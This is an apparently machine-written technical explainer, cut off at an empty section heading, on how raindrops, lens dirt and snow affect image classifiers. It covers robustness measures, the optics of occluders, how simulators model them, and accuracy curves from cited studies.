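# Robustness of image classifiers to raindrops, dirt and other natural occlusions

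## What an occlusion is and when a classifier counts as robust to it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bus" or "stop sign". Outdoors, a water drop on the lens, falling snow, a splash of mud or a branch often gets between the object and the camera. Each of these is an occluder, meaning anything between the object and the sensor that hides or distorts part of the image. Many occlusions don't change the classifier's label, but sometimes a very small one does. In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show a 70 km/h speed limit sign that a network classifies as 30 km/h after a change to a patch of 5 × 5 pixels.

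### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to them, very often one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights are set by training. The last layer produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes this as F(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x), where fₖ(x) is the score of class k for the image x. Many programs then convert the scores to probabilities, which keeps their order and therefore the label the same.

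The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a network with three classes gives a clean photograph the scores bus 5.2, lorry 3.9 and tram 1.1, so the label is "bus" and the margin is 1.3. Large raindrops on the lens then change the scores to 3.0, 2.1 and 0.4. The bus score has fallen by 2.2, more than the original margin, but the label is still "bus" because the lorry score fell too, leaving a margin of 0.9. A single small drop elsewhere might instead give 4.8, 5.0 and 1.0, which changes the label to "lorry" even though the bus score fell by only 0.4. Whether an occluder changes the label depends on the difference between the leading class and its nearest rival, so it can't be determined from the fall in the correct class's score alone.

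Most image classifiers are one of two kinds of network. One kind, the convolutional network, applies small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, at every position of the image. Each filter gives a high output where the pixels under it resemble a certain pattern, such as an edge. Pooling then summarises neighbouring outputs, for instance by keeping the largest of every four, so that the grid of outputs shrinks and each remaining number depends on a wider area of the image. After many rounds of filtering and pooling, the last layers combine the results into class scores. A raindrop therefore disturbs only nearby values at first, and its influence spreads in deeper layers. Pooling also discards some information about where things are. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) reports an example from saliency maps, which score each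 image region by its estimated influence on the prediction. In the maps of one tiger photograph, the later layers of a convolutional network located the occluding stripes poorly.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches. In each layer, every patch receives information from all the others through an operation called attention, which computes how much weight to give each one. A drop on one patch can therefore affect distant patches from the first layer on, but the network can also give that patch little weight. King and colleagues compared the most active fifth of the saliency map with and without coloured or black stripes over the object. In the last layer of a convolutional network, 58 to 70 per cent of the area active with the stripes present had also been active in the clean image, compared with 26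 to 29 per cent for a transformer. Both networks had labelled all the images in their comparisons correctly, so a prediction can stay correct even when the image regions that appear to support it change. However, the two networks were compared on different sets of images, and the method suits convolutional networks better, so the gap is a rough indication at most.

### What different occluders do to the view

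Opacity and coverage help to compare occluders. An opacity map gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how much of its value the occluder replaces. Coverage is the share of the image, or of the object where stated, that occluders affect. Neither quantity describes what replaces the lost view, which also matters.

An adherent drop, which sits on the lens or on glass in front of it, is transparent but hides things by bending light. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) compares it to a second lens that distorts and blurs. *Attentive Generative Adversarial Network for Raindrop Removal from a Single Image* (2017) explains that a pixel inside the drop receives light from the whole surroundings instead of from one point of the scene. The small image inside the drop is mostly blurred because the camera focuses on the distant scene. Some of the true background still shows through, mainly near the rim.

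During an ordinary exposure of around 30 milliseconds, a falling raindrop travels far enough to smear into a line, called a rain streak. According to *GTAV-NightRain* (2022), a streak's brightness depends on the drop, the background and the exposure time. *Single Image Deraining* (2019), a survey of methods for removing rain from photographs, notes that most simulations simply lay streaks over the background. Each streak has low opacity, and a scene can contain thousands of them.

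Snowflakes in the air are large enough for a camera to record individually, while the droplets in haze are too small, and *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) uses this difference to separate the two kinds of weather. Falling flakes cover parts of the scene without distorting the rest of it. But snow that settles on the lens can, together with ice, block the view completely, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026).

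Dirt mostly absorbs light. It is so close to the lens that it is far out of focus, so a speck appears as a dark spot with soft edges. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test kit for robots that map their surroundings by camera, draws such spots in a chosen size, opacity and colour and keeps the pattern the same in every frame.

Solid objects in the scene completely replace the pixels they cover, usually with sharp edges and their own visual content. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, give the example of cats behind a suitcase, a boot and another cat. They treat fences and foliage separately as diffuse occluders, because the viewer sees the object through many small gaps. Results for suitcases may not apply to raindrops, because a drop adds blur while a suitcase adds a second recognisable object.

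### Measuring robustness

The simplest effect to record is a label change, where the classifier gives the occluded image a different label from the clean one. Accuracy loss is the fall in the share of images labelled correctly. Labels can change without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly. If raindrops make ten of its correct labels wrong and ten of its wrong labels correct, its accuracy is still 80 per cent, although at least 20 labels have changed. A classifier that labels every image "bus" never changes its label, even if most of the images show something else.

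Average-case robustness is how often a classifier labels an image correctly, or keeps its original label, under occluders drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives formulas for both versions. Let f be the classifier, x an image with true label y, and c an alteration drawn at random with roughly the frequency it has in the world. Average accuracy under alteration is the expected probability that f(c(x)) = y. Average stability is the expected probability that f(c(x)) = f(x), which doesn't require a true label. The same network gets a different score under a different distribution, such as drizzle instead of a downpour.

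A classifier is robust in the worst case if no occluder in a stated set changes its label. Guo and colleagues call a network locally robust for an image x₀ and a set Ω of altered versions of it if the network gives every image in Ω the same label as x₀. A single exception, however rare, means the network is not robust on that set. A proof that there is no exception is called a certificate.

Average-case and worst-case robustness can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose there are 100 test images, all correctly labelled when clean, and one drop that can land in any of 1,000 equally likely positions. For classifier A, each image has exactly one position at which the drop changes the label. Its average-case robustness is 99.9 per cent, but its worst-case robustness is zero because no image survives all positions. Classifier B keeps the correct label at every position on 90 of the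 images and loses it at half the positions on the other ten, so it scores 95 per cent on average and 90 per cent in the worst case. Random testing would also tend to overstate A's worst-case robustness, since testing 100 random positions on one image has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the bad one.

Gaps of this kind are well known for noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) found that the random noise a network tolerates exceeds the smallest harmful change by a factor of around the square root of the number of input values, or about 390 for a 224 × 224 colour image. This result applies to noise that can vary freely at every pixel. A drop can vary in far fewer ways, so the result doesn't establish the factor for drops.

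The right measure depends on the use. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that outside of deliberate attacks the worst case is often unnecessary, because for safety it can be enough to keep the share of harmful alterations below an acceptable level, even if it isn't zero. This view suits raindrops, since no one chooses where they land. It suits dirt somewhat less well, because a speck in a bad place can stay there for picture after picture, and an average over all the places it might have landed doesn't describe the risk for that camera. The average also requires a believable distribution of drops, whereas a worst-case statement only requires someone to specify which drops it covers.

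### Why a bound on small changes does not describe a drop

Most research on worst-case robustness defines the set Ω as every image whose difference from the original has a length, or norm, below some small bound. One common norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Another, the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Under either norm, the changes are usually thought of as faint and spread over the image. An occluder instead makes large changes to a few pixels and leaves the others unchanged. Guo and colleagues give the example of a black occluder over a white pixel, which changes the pixel's value from 255 to 0.

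Enlarging the bound until it allows the occluder can make the robustness requirement impossible to meet. A drop might cover 20 × 20 pixels of a 224 × 224 greyscale image, 0.8 per cent of the area, and shift each of those pixels by 200 levels. With the largest-change norm, the bound then has to be 200. But a bound of 128 already lets every pixel of every image move to the same middle grey. A photograph of a bus and one of a tram could both become that blank grey image, and no classifier can give it both labels.

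The Euclidean norm is slightly better but still unsuitable. The drop's change has length 4,000, and a bound that large also allows a change of about 18 levels at every pixel, in any pattern. Modas notes that alterations too faint for people to see can change a network's label when someone tailors them to the network. So a network may fail this test because of patterns that no drop could produce. A bound small enough to exclude those patterns also excludes the drop, so a proof of robustness within it is no evidence of robustness to the drop.

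Describing the occluder itself avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues fix the size of a rectangle and let Ω contain the image with that rectangle at every possible position. In a uniform occlusion, the covered region has a single colour. In a multiform occlusion, each covered pixel may vary separately within a bound around its original value. A rectangle is a crude approximation of a drop, but Ω now contains almost only occlusions.

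A similar, earlier method from software testing, *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), searched for images on which several networks disagreed. One version of the search added only tiny black rectangles to the images, to imitate dirt on a camera lens. The method found failures but could not show that none remained.

### When the label ought to stay the same

Counting an unchanged label as success, as we have so far, is surely right for a small drop in a corner of the sky, but not for every occlusion. Suppose mud covers the first digit of two speed signs, 30 and 80, and makes their photographs identical. A classifier that keeps its label on one must then change it on the other. The sensible response is to withhold an answer, which is not the same kind of failure as reading 80 as 30. When the occlusion is a solid object, a changed label may even be correct, since "suitcase" is a fair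 description of a picture in which a suitcase hides most of the cat.

Kassaw and colleagues call a model robust if its accuracy does not degrade much faster than necessary, since even an optimal classifier might lose accuracy as an occluder removes information. Nobody has the optimal classifier, so they use people as an estimate of it. Twenty participants each sorted 200 pictures into 23 classes. Excluding two outliers, they were right 94.7 per cent of the time when nothing hid the object, 86.2 per cent when up to half of it was hidden, and 80.0 per cent when more than half was hidden. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) describes an earlier five-class experiment in which people stayed accurate until roughly half the object was hidden, then declined quickly, and reached chance level when none of it was visible.

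Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn the comparison into a rule that a program can check: if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's. They measure the visible change on a scale that starts at 0 for no loss of visual quality and approaches 1 as the visual information disappears. They estimate how far along this scale human performance holds from experiments with about 2,000 people. The rule has two forms, one requiring that accuracy not fall within the range people tolerate, and the other that the share of unchanged labels not fall. For artificial frost, the limits were 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for unchanged labels. Both forms apply to a whole collection of images, so a network can satisfy them and still change its label on a particular image. Frost was the only one of their eight alterations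 that depicts an occluder, and adherent drops would need their own experiment.

Human performance as a standard also varies with the test conditions. King and colleagues showed 165 people an object behind stripes for 150 milliseconds, then a clear picture, and asked whether the two objects were of the same class. Accuracy was 93.0 per cent without stripes, 87.4 per cent with black stripes and 85.5 per cent with stripes coloured like the surrounding scene, although the stripes were in the same places each time. So even for people, the share of the object that is covered does not determine when a wrong answer is excusable. People might well have done better with more time to look.

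## How drops, dirt and snow change an image, and how they are simulated

### The blending rule

One formula describes what most occluders do to a pixel. Let x be the pixel's value in the clean image, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Let a be the opacity at that pixel, and o the occluder's appearance, meaning the value that the occluder itself contributes there. The camera then records

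x' = (1 − a)·x + a·o

For example, two pixels on the pale background of a speed sign might both have the value 0.8. A drop covers the first with opacity 0.6 and contributes a blurred value of 0.5, so the pixel becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. Dirt with opacity 0.9 and the value 0.1 covers the second, which becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

An occluder with value o and opacity a changes a pixel of value x by a·(o − x), so the change depends on the contrast between occluder and background as well as on the opacity. A snowflake with value 0.85 and opacity 0.9 raises a pixel of value 0.8 by only 0.045, but it raises a pixel on a black tyre from 0.1 to 0.775.

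Where a and o are roughly constant over an area, the occluder also multiplies the difference between neighbouring pixels by 1 − a. A dark digit with the value 0.2 differs from the sign's background by 0.6. Under the dirt, the digit becomes 0.11 and the background 0.17, a difference of 0.06. That is about 15 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so the file still records the digit, but a filter that measures edges gives only a tenth of its former output.

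*Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025) uses the same rule for photographs taken through dirty windows, but its alpha is the share of light that gets through, which is 1 − a here. The rule's first term is the weakened light from the scene. The second is light that the occluder adds by scattering it from the surroundings or reflecting it from its own surface. Thin dirt can therefore brighten a dark scene, even though dirt mostly absorbs light.

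### Optics of drops and specks

A drop's field of view depends on its shape. A falling drop is nearly a ball, and Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, put its field of view at 165 degrees, while common cameras cover about 70 to 100. They calculate the drop's brightness by multiplying the average brightness of that wide view by 0.94, for refraction, and adding 0.06 times the average brightness of the entire surroundings, for reflection. A drop in front of a dark road can thus look bright because it brings in light from a part of the sky outside the picture. Drops on glass are flatter, and their shape depends on gravity and on how the water clings to the glass, so these figures apply only roughly to them.

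Halder and colleagues calculate the blur of drops outside the camera's focus with a standard lens formula. If the lens has focal length f and f-number N and focuses at distance p, a point at distance d spreads into a disc with the diameter

f²·|d − p| / (N·d·(p − f))

Suppose a small camera has focal length f = 6 mm, f-number N = 2 and pixels 3 micrometres wide, and focuses at 6 metres. A point on a windscreen 10 cm away blurs into a spot about 59 pixels wide. A falling drop at 4 metres is blurred by only half a pixel, so it stays sharp. Rain streaks can therefore add fine lines to an image.

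Being out of focus also limits how opaque dirt can look in the image. Each pixel collects light through the whole opening of the lens, which is 3 mm wide in this example. An opaque speck 1 mm wide can block only a ninth of that opening, so its opacity in the image never exceeds about 0.11. A splash 5 mm wide can block the opening completely. In Li and Cao's photographs, taken through glass 3 to 12 cm in front of the lens, thick dirt produced a fully blocked core with a blurred rim, and thin dirt produced only the blur. Dirt on glass right against the lens acts more like a smaller opening, which dims the image and preserves some of its fine detail.

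### Simulated drops on the lens

The simplest simulators blur the picture wherever a drop sits. Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) built one in *AdvRain* to design drop patterns for a transparent sticker on a camera lens. Its inputs are the image and the number, radius and positions of the drops. Each drop's outline combines a circle with an oval, and the program merges two drops if the centre of one overlaps the other. Inside the outline, a Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving nearer neighbours more weight. A fish-eye distortion then imitates the curved surface. In the blending rule, a is 1 inside the drop and o is a blurred, bulging copy of the pixels nearby, so a simulated drop over a dark car stays dark even though a real one might show the sky.

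A look-up table can shift parts of the image further than a local blur can. *I Can See Clearly Now* uses a small texture as the table, storing a horizontal shift R, a vertical shift G and a thickness B for each point of the drop. The pixel at column u and row v shows the scene from column u + R·B and row v + G·B. With R = 40 and B = 0.5, for example, column 100 shows what was at column 120. A separate opacity layer blends the drop with the background and with other drops. The method is fast, but there is no image data to use when a shift points beyond the edge of the photograph.

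Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present Occluded nuScenes, an altered copy of a large collection of driving recordings. To simulate water, they first smear the picture in one direction, as an uneven film of water might, using a randomly rotated and scaled blur kernel. They then blend in a layer of randomly placed drop shapes with an opacity of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The formula applies the blur to the whole picture, so the areas between the drops also lose detail. Those areas would stay clear on a real lens with a few separate drops, so this effect is closer to a wet or fogged lens.

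Physics-based simulators trace light through the water. NRTK's *Water Droplets Simulation Module*, part of a toolkit for testing image-recognition software, computes refraction from the refractive indices of air (1.0) and water (1.33), the angle of the glass and the camera's focal length. It then applies a Gaussian blur to imitate the lack of focus. The user chooses the number of drops, a range of relative sizes and the strength of the blur. Because the blur is set independently of the camera, a user can easily simulate a sharp drop that the camera could never produce.

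Volk, Müller and colleagues, in *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, use a more elaborate method from the University of Tübingen. The program uses photographs from two neighbouring cameras to calculate the distance of each point and rebuild the scene in three dimensions. It then scatters drops over a virtual windscreen, set 10 cm in front of the camera at an angle of 63 degrees, and traces rays of light through them into the scene. The average drop radius grows with the rainfall rate, from 0.3 mm to 0.8 mm in the heaviest rain, while the number of drops depends instead on how often the wiper passes. The reconstruction is still limited to what the two cameras recorded, whereas a real drop gathers light from a much wider area.

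Simulators also differ in how they model the shape of a drop. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) describes earlier models that draw the drop's surface with Bézier curves, which need only a few control points, and others that derive it from gravity and surface tension. The shape determines which part of the scene appears where in the drop, so two simulators can cover the same pixels and still give a classifier different images.

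### Simulated dirt and snow

Simulating dirt takes less optics than simulating raindrops. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* draws soft-edged specks whose opacity falls off from the middle along a bell curve. Where specks overlap, it uses the higher opacity, which prevents unnaturally black patches but can also make the dirt too faint. For example, two small specks side by side on the glass, each blocking 30 per cent of the lens opening, together block 60 per cent where their blurred discs overlap, but the program applies an opacity of only 30 per cent there.

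Kumar and colleagues divide the image into a 10 × 10 grid, place dirt patches at random in each cell and make them stronger in bright areas. They then multiply three such layers by an opacity between 0.1 and 0.3, add them to the image and cut off values below black or above white. Because the layers are added rather than blended, a layer that adds −0.2 to both the digit and the background of the speed sign changes them from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0 and 0.6, which leaves the difference between them at 0.6. Blending with opaque dirt would have removed most of that difference. Their other effect for a soiled lens softens the outlines of real soiling and blurs the image inside them, so it removes detail without the darkening that thick mud causes.

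Snow simulators are cruder. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) scatter grey dots 1 to 3 pixels wide over photographs of vehicles. For rain, they use grey streaks within five degrees of vertical. Both patterns are fully opaque (a = 1, o = 0.5), and the program adds dots or streaks until they cover exactly the chosen share of the image. This controls coverage precisely but ignores optics. Real flakes are usually brighter than mid-grey, vary in size with distance and blur close to the camera. Guesmi and colleagues describe an older method, FakeWeather, that lays fixed masks for rain, snow and hail over images of only 32 × 32 pixels, with visibly blocky results. None of these methods simulates wet snow sliding down a lens, which would need to be opaque like dirt at one edge and refract light like a drop at the other.

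### Falling rain in millimetres per hour

Halder and colleagues add simulated rain to an image using the distance of each pixel and a rainfall rate, where around 10 mm/h is moderate rain and above 50 mm/h is heavy. They treat distant and nearby drops separately because only about 1.2 per cent of the drops in 50 mm/h rain are large enough in the image to fill a pixel.

The distant drops act together like haze. The share of light that passes through them is e^(−0.312·R^0.67·d), where R is the rainfall rate in mm/h and d is the distance in kilometres. At 50 mm/h, 65 per cent of the light from an object 100 metres away reaches the camera. The rest of the object's pixel value comes from daylight that the rain scatters towards the camera, so the blending rule applies again, with an opacity that is 0.35 at this distance and increases for objects farther away.

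For nearby drops, a physical simulation calculates where each drop of at least 1 mm is at the start and end of the exposure. The program picks the best match among 20 streak images, each available in 10 versions for different wobbles of the falling drop, and warps it into position. It sets the streak's brightness by estimating the surroundings from the photograph, then blurs the streak according to distance and blends it in. Finally, it restores the picture's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

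The opacity of a streak depends on how much of the exposure the drop spends in front of each pixel. If the drop covers a pixel for 1 millisecond of a 30-millisecond exposure, its opacity is at most 1/30. At that opacity, a drop as bright as a white sky raises a pixel's brightness from 0.8 to 0.807, which nobody would notice, or from 0.1 to 0.13, an increase of 30 per cent. Streaks are also visible only against darker backgrounds in the photographs and simulations of Halder and colleagues. The opaque grey streaks of van Woerden and colleagues therefore test robustness to fine, scattered occlusion more than to rain.

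Two rainfalls with the same rate can affect an image differently, because the rate measures only the volume of water. One drop 4 mm across contains as much water as 64 drops 1 mm across, but the small drops together block four times the area. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) found that a facility that sprays water to test driving systems could come close to a target rate, but its drops differed in size and speed from those in natural rain. A computer simulation can follow a measured distribution of drop sizes. Halder and colleagues use one from Ottawa, but drop sizes vary from place to place.

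Researchers can also tie a simulation to the rainfall rate by comparing its images with photographs of real rain. *Challenges of YOLO Series for Object Detection in Extremely Heavy Rain* (2023) describes an experiment that added between 10 and 5,000 drops to a picture and looked for the number that best matched a real photograph. One measure of similarity used the differences between individual pixels, and the other compared brightness, contrast and structure. The number of drops was linearly related to the rainfall rate. A simulation with drops of the wrong size could still match the photograph if it had enough of them.

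Rain also wets the scene itself. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) add reflections to the ground, then puddles, fog, and ten layers of streaks, each for a different range of distances. Reflections and puddles change the scene rather than the path between it and the camera, so they are not occluders. But every photograph of a rainy street contains them, so we can't attribute all of a classifier's errors on such photographs to drops.

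### Why the settings are hard to compare

Each simulator measures the amount of occlusion in its own way.

| Simulator | Setting | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues | number of drops | 10 to 40 |
| NRTK | number of drops; relative size | 20, 50 or 200; 0 to 1.5 |
| Volk and colleagues | drops on the whole windscreen | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Kumar and colleagues | opacity | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
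| *SLAM Adversarial Lab* | number of dirt specks | 15, 40, 80 or 150 |
| van Woerden and colleagues | coverage | 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 5 |
| Halder and colleagues | rainfall rate | 5 to more than 300 mm/h |

Only one row gives coverage directly. Twenty round drops with a radius of 10 pixels cover at most 12.5 per cent of a 224 × 224 image, and less if they overlap. Coverage for the Tübingen windscreen can't be calculated from the drop count alone, because most of the drops lie outside the camera's view. A setting called "heavy" in one study can therefore be a milder test than one called "light" in another.

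### Drops from a learned generator

A generator can also learn what drops look like from photographs, without modelling their optics. In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained one called AdvRD on 1,119 pairs of photographs, each showing a scene with and without real drops. AdvRD is based on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both.

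During training, an encoder compresses a real photograph with drops into 64 numbers. The generator combines these numbers with features of the clean photograph to produce a new version with drops. Of the four penalties used in training, one is high when the discriminator classifies the image as artificial. Another keeps the 64 numbers close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that drawing new random numbers later gives new drops. A third adds up the pixel changes, because drops should leave most of the picture unchanged.

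The remaining penalty comes from an image classifier and pushes its error score towards a fixed target, which is 2 in the main version. With the usual logarithmic score, a value of 2 means the classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 14 per cent. The generator therefore learns to produce drops that are hard for the classifier rather than typical ones. After training, Liu and colleagues also search among the 64 numbers for a pattern that misleads a particular classifier. For both reasons, an average over AdvRD images is not an estimate of how a classifier performs in ordinary rain.

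The generator has no setting for the size, position or number of drops. It can reproduce features of real drops that nobody has put into a formula, including the blur, but only as they appear in its training photographs. Another lens or focus distance would require new photographs.

### Testing whether the result is realistic

The easiest way to check a simulation is by eye, and Kumar and colleagues relied on this to judge whether their occlusions looked natural. Halder and colleagues asked 35 people to rate the realism of 30 images on a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs of rain scored 0.78 on average, Halder and colleagues' simulation 0.57, and three earlier simulations 0.41, 0.31 and 0.12. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) extended the method with rain generated by a learned model, both alone and combined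 with the physical model. They reported ratings up to 73 per cent higher than those of earlier work.

Such ratings depend on which images people see. In a study by Tijink and colleagues with 77 participants, about 61 per cent of the ratings for their method were 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with about 60 per cent for TPSeNCE, a learned generator. But the researchers had first discarded TPSeNCE images with obvious faults, such as misplaced puddles. The TPSeNCE score therefore covers only its better images, whereas a classifier test would normally include all of them.

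Because people may also overlook differences that matter to a program, Volk and colleagues counted how many of the 20 strongest corner points in a scene a simple algorithm could still match to a clean reference image. Without rain, it matched 16.27 on average. In real rain of 52 mm/h it matched 15.71, and in simulated rain of 40 and 70 mm/h it matched 15.57 and 13.86. Linear interpolation between the two simulated values gives about 14.9 at 52 mm/h, a loss of roughly 1.4 matches, compared with 0.6 in real rain. This suggests that the simulated rain is somewhat too harsh at a given rate, although the comparison used only seven frames. It also tested only falling rain, so it does not show how realistic the drops on the virtual windscreen are.

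A more practical test is to train on simulated rain and measure performance on real rain. Halder and colleagues report that such training improved object detection by 15 per cent and the labelling of image regions by 35 per cent on real rainy recordings. The simulation must therefore share some useful features with real rain, but it does not necessarily cause the same errors, since training on a harsher or simpler disturbance can also help.

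*Unsupervised Network for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (2024) reports a big difference between the synthetic and real adherent drops in RainDS, a collection of paired images. It attributes the difference to the drop and the background not being in focus together in real photographs. It therefore used only the 248 real pairs.

### What the AdvRD figure measures

Liu and colleagues tested AdvRD with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of how similar two sets of images are. A recognition network turns each image into a list of features. For each set, the method calculates the mean m of these lists and their covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

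‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is just the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

They split the real drop photographs at random into two halves and made artificial drop images from the clean photographs of the first half. The distance between these artificial images and the second half averaged 34.03 over ten splits, compared with 33.28 between the two real halves. They conclude from the ratio of 1.023 that the artificial drops have almost the same distribution as real ones.

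The comparison may depend less on the drops than it appears to. The artificial images show the same scenes as the first half, but the second half shows other scenes, so differences between scenes affect both distances. The published table doesn't include a useful control, the distance from the clean photographs of the first half to the second half. If that were also near 33, the ratio would show very little about drops. The measure does respond somewhat to the generator, since raising the target for the classifier's error from 2 to 10 increased the ratio to 1.180.

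Even a perfect ratio would not show that a classifier reacts the same way to real and artificial drops. Suppose half of all real drops leave a classifier's margin unchanged and the other half lower it by 2. Suppose also that one in ten artificial drops lowers the margin by 4 and the rest lower it by two thirds. Both sets have a mean change of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance calculated from this one feature is zero. But on an image with a margin of 3, real drops never change the label, while artificial ones change it 10 per cent of the time. On an image with a margin of 1.5, real drops change the label 50 per cent of the time and artificial ones 10 per cent. The distance misses these differences because label changes depend on the extremes of the distribution and on the individual image, which it does not measure.

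Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing a classifier's errors on simulated and real drops. On a collection of general photographs, simulated drops from their AdvRD search misled a classifier on 64.5 per cent of the images, and real drops on a moving pane of glass did so on 92.0 per cent. On two collections of road signs, AdvRD had the higher rate, with 72.6 per cent against 54.0 for real drops on one and 66.6 against 59.0 on the other. These gaps don't measure how realistic the simulated drops are, because the two searches differed. Real drops counted as misleading the classifier if they did so in one frame of a five-second video, while the AdvRD search adjusted the drops to each image for a limited number of steps.

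A fair test would need images of the same scene clean, with real drops, and with simulated drops in matching places, without a search for harmful patterns in either case. Suitable photographs can be taken. *Rainy screens* (2020) describes a two-part chamber placed in front of a stereo camera, with one half kept dry and the other sprayed with water, which was used to produce 50,000 image pairs. Li and Cao instead kept one camera on a tripod and swapped a dirty pane for an identical clean one, which avoids the slight difference in viewpoint between stereo images. The test should compare label changes image by image. If real and simulated drops each change the labels of 20 images out of 100, but only five images are affected by both, the simulator gives the right error rate but fails to predict which images are at risk.

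## How the amount and kind of occlusion affect accuracy

### Accuracy curves and the area under them

Researchers measure how coverage affects a classifier by occluding the same test images at several levels, from 0 to 100 per cent, and plotting the accuracy at each level. If every image gets its own random arrangement of drops or flakes, each point on the curve is an average over many placements. A placement chosen to mislead the classifier can reduce accuracy to well below this average.

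To summarise such a curve in one number, van Woerden and colleagues use the normalised area under the curve (NAUC). Let A₀ be the accuracy on clean images and A₁ to Aₙ the accuracies at n further levels of coverage, equally spaced up to 100 per cent. Then

NAUC = (1 / (n·A₀)) · Σ (Aᵢ₋₁ + Aᵢ) / 2

where i runs from 1 to n. (Their printed formula divides by n − 1, which must be a slip, because a classifier with constant accuracy would then score above 1.) Suppose a classifier keeps 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of its clean accuracy at coverages of 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent. The averages over the three steps are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40, so the NAUC is their mean, 0.70.

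Very different curves can have the same area. A classifier that keeps 1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 of its clean accuracy also scores 0.70, but it loses three times as much as the other classifier at the first step, so it would be the worse choice for a lens with a few drops on it. The area weights every coverage level equally, so most of it comes from levels higher than a few drops would produce.

Dividing by A₀ also favours classifiers with low clean accuracy. With 18 equally common classes, a classifier that receives only blank images is right 5.6 per cent of the time. That is 16 per cent of clean accuracy for a classifier that starts at 34.8 per cent, but only 6 per cent for one that starts at 88.5 per cent. It therefore helps to report the average accuracy over all coverages too, which is the NAUC multiplied by A₀.

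### Dots, streaks and solid areas over military vehicles

The most detailed curves come from van Woerden and colleagues, who tested CLIP-type models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, with about 30 test images per type. These models learn from pictures and their captions. They can do zero-shot classification, which means labelling a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, without any training on examples of those classes.

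Besides the dots for snow and the streaks for rain described earlier, the test uses six vertical bars, random cells of a 10 × 10 grid, and a straight edge that advances from the left until it covers the whole image. All five patterns are the same opaque grey, and coverage is the share of the image they hide. One of the smaller models, PE-Core ViT-B, had a NAUC of 44.1 per cent under the streaks and 47.4 per cent under the dots, compared with 68.9 per cent under the advancing edge. A larger version, PE-Core ViT-L, started at 81.0 per cent accuracy and, at around 80 per cent coverage, lost 21.6 points under the bars and 60.2 under the streaks.

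These figures suggest that scattered occluders do more harm than one solid area of the same size. But van Woerden and colleagues did not measure how much of the vehicle was hidden, which can differ even when the same share of the image is covered. If a vehicle spans the middle 60 per cent of the image's width, the advancing edge hides none of it at 20 per cent coverage and all of it at 80 per cent. Evenly spread dots hide about 20 and 80 per cent of the vehicle at those levels.

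A rough calculation shows that this can't explain the gap. Suppose accuracy depends only on how much of the vehicle is hidden. Accuracy would then be higher under the edge than under dots at low coverage and lower at high coverage, and the two differences would largely cancel. Given its result for dots, PE-Core ViT-B would have a NAUC of about 50 per cent under the edge, or about 54 per cent in the extreme case of a very narrow vehicle, which the edge hides all at once at 50 per cent coverage. Both values are well below the measured 68.9. The calculation only requires the vehicles to be in the middle of the picture on average.

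The grid can be compared more directly with the dots, because both hide, on average, the same share of the vehicle as of the image. PE-Core ViT-B had a NAUC of 59.3 per cent under the grid, 12 points higher than under the dots. Finer occluders therefore did more harm at equal coverage, at least when they were opaque, unlike real rain streaks.

The type of network made a big difference under fine patterns. The convolutional CLIP model RN50x4 and the transformer ViT-B/16 are similar in size, and both labelled 34.8 per cent of the clean images correctly. Under the dots, the convolutional network had a NAUC of 38.2 per cent and the transformer 60.0. Under the advancing edge, they were almost equal at 72.2 and 74.8. The normalisation can't have caused the difference, because both networks had the same accuracy on clean images. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once, and with about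 540 images a single accuracy has a standard error of around 2 points. Gaps of 20 points are much larger than this error, but gaps of 2 or 3 points may be chance.

### Larger models and fine-tuning

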